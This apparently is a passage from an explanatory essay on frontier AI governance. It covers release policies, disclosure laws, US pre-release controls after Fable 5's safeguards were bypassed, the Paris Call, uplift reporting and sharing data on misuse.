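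Under Google DeepMind's policy, the company can consider, when deciding whether to release a model, whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic gives a similar problem as its reason for no longer promising to keep risks acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do. Both companies argue that some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them, which only governments could require.

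### What governments have done

Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit that law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework has its own risk tiers for cyberattacks. Publishing a policy lets outsiders notice when a company weakens it or fails to follow it, but doesn't ensure that the policy is good.

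The United States has gone further since June 2026, with less formal rules. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the measures in October. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

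Cyber risk appears to have been the reason for the action against Anthropic. ThreatCluster reports that the department acted after the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded by strengthening its protection against cyber misuse. That account gives the order of events but not the department's own explanation. The link is weaker for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber ability High, so cyber risk is a plausible reason for the government's request, but the company's rating doesn't establish that it was the reason.

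In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government would not disclose details of the arrangement, and this secrecy makes such questions hard to settle.

Governments have good reason to act before a model's release. They may know about threats that a developer doesn't, and nobody can take back the help a model has already given to attackers. The June withdrawal also seems to have led to a better safeguard within three weeks. But it also left defenders without the models for 19 days. Companies can't easily prepare for rules they haven't seen, and a government with this much discretion could favour one developer over another or act for reasons unrelated to safety. Published criteria would address much of this criticism and still let governments act quickly.

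One missing criterion is how serious a safeguard failure must be before the government steps in. A weakness that gets a model to answer one minor question calls for a milder response than one that gets it to answer nearly anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity scale, which it calls an early draft, and has set up a programme for researchers to report weaknesses. The scale could make government action more predictable, but companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to judge them.

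International agreement has been limited. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, which oversee most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

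### Reporting uplift and sharing data on misuse

Other proposals would give governments and competitors better information. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to require developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and keep disclosing results and incidents. Meserole wants more tests based on realistic attacks, including uplift studies.

Uplift reports would be most useful if companies measured the same things. RAND's two studies suggest that testing only people using chatbots could make a dangerous model look safe. A good report would also cover agents working alone, with the safeguards on and off, and include the cost of each success.

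Companies could also share what they learn from misuse. An attacker banned by one developer can move to another, which has to detect them from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Meserole says companies need clearer guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law, and on whether information they give the government could become public. He also recommends sharing a few useful warnings instead of large amounts of data.

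Sharing a list of flagged users creates privacy problems. If one company wrongly flags a researcher, that person could lose access to several models at once, so the list would need an appeals process. It would still miss many attackers, because all six members of the Forum are American companies and attackers also use Chinese models.
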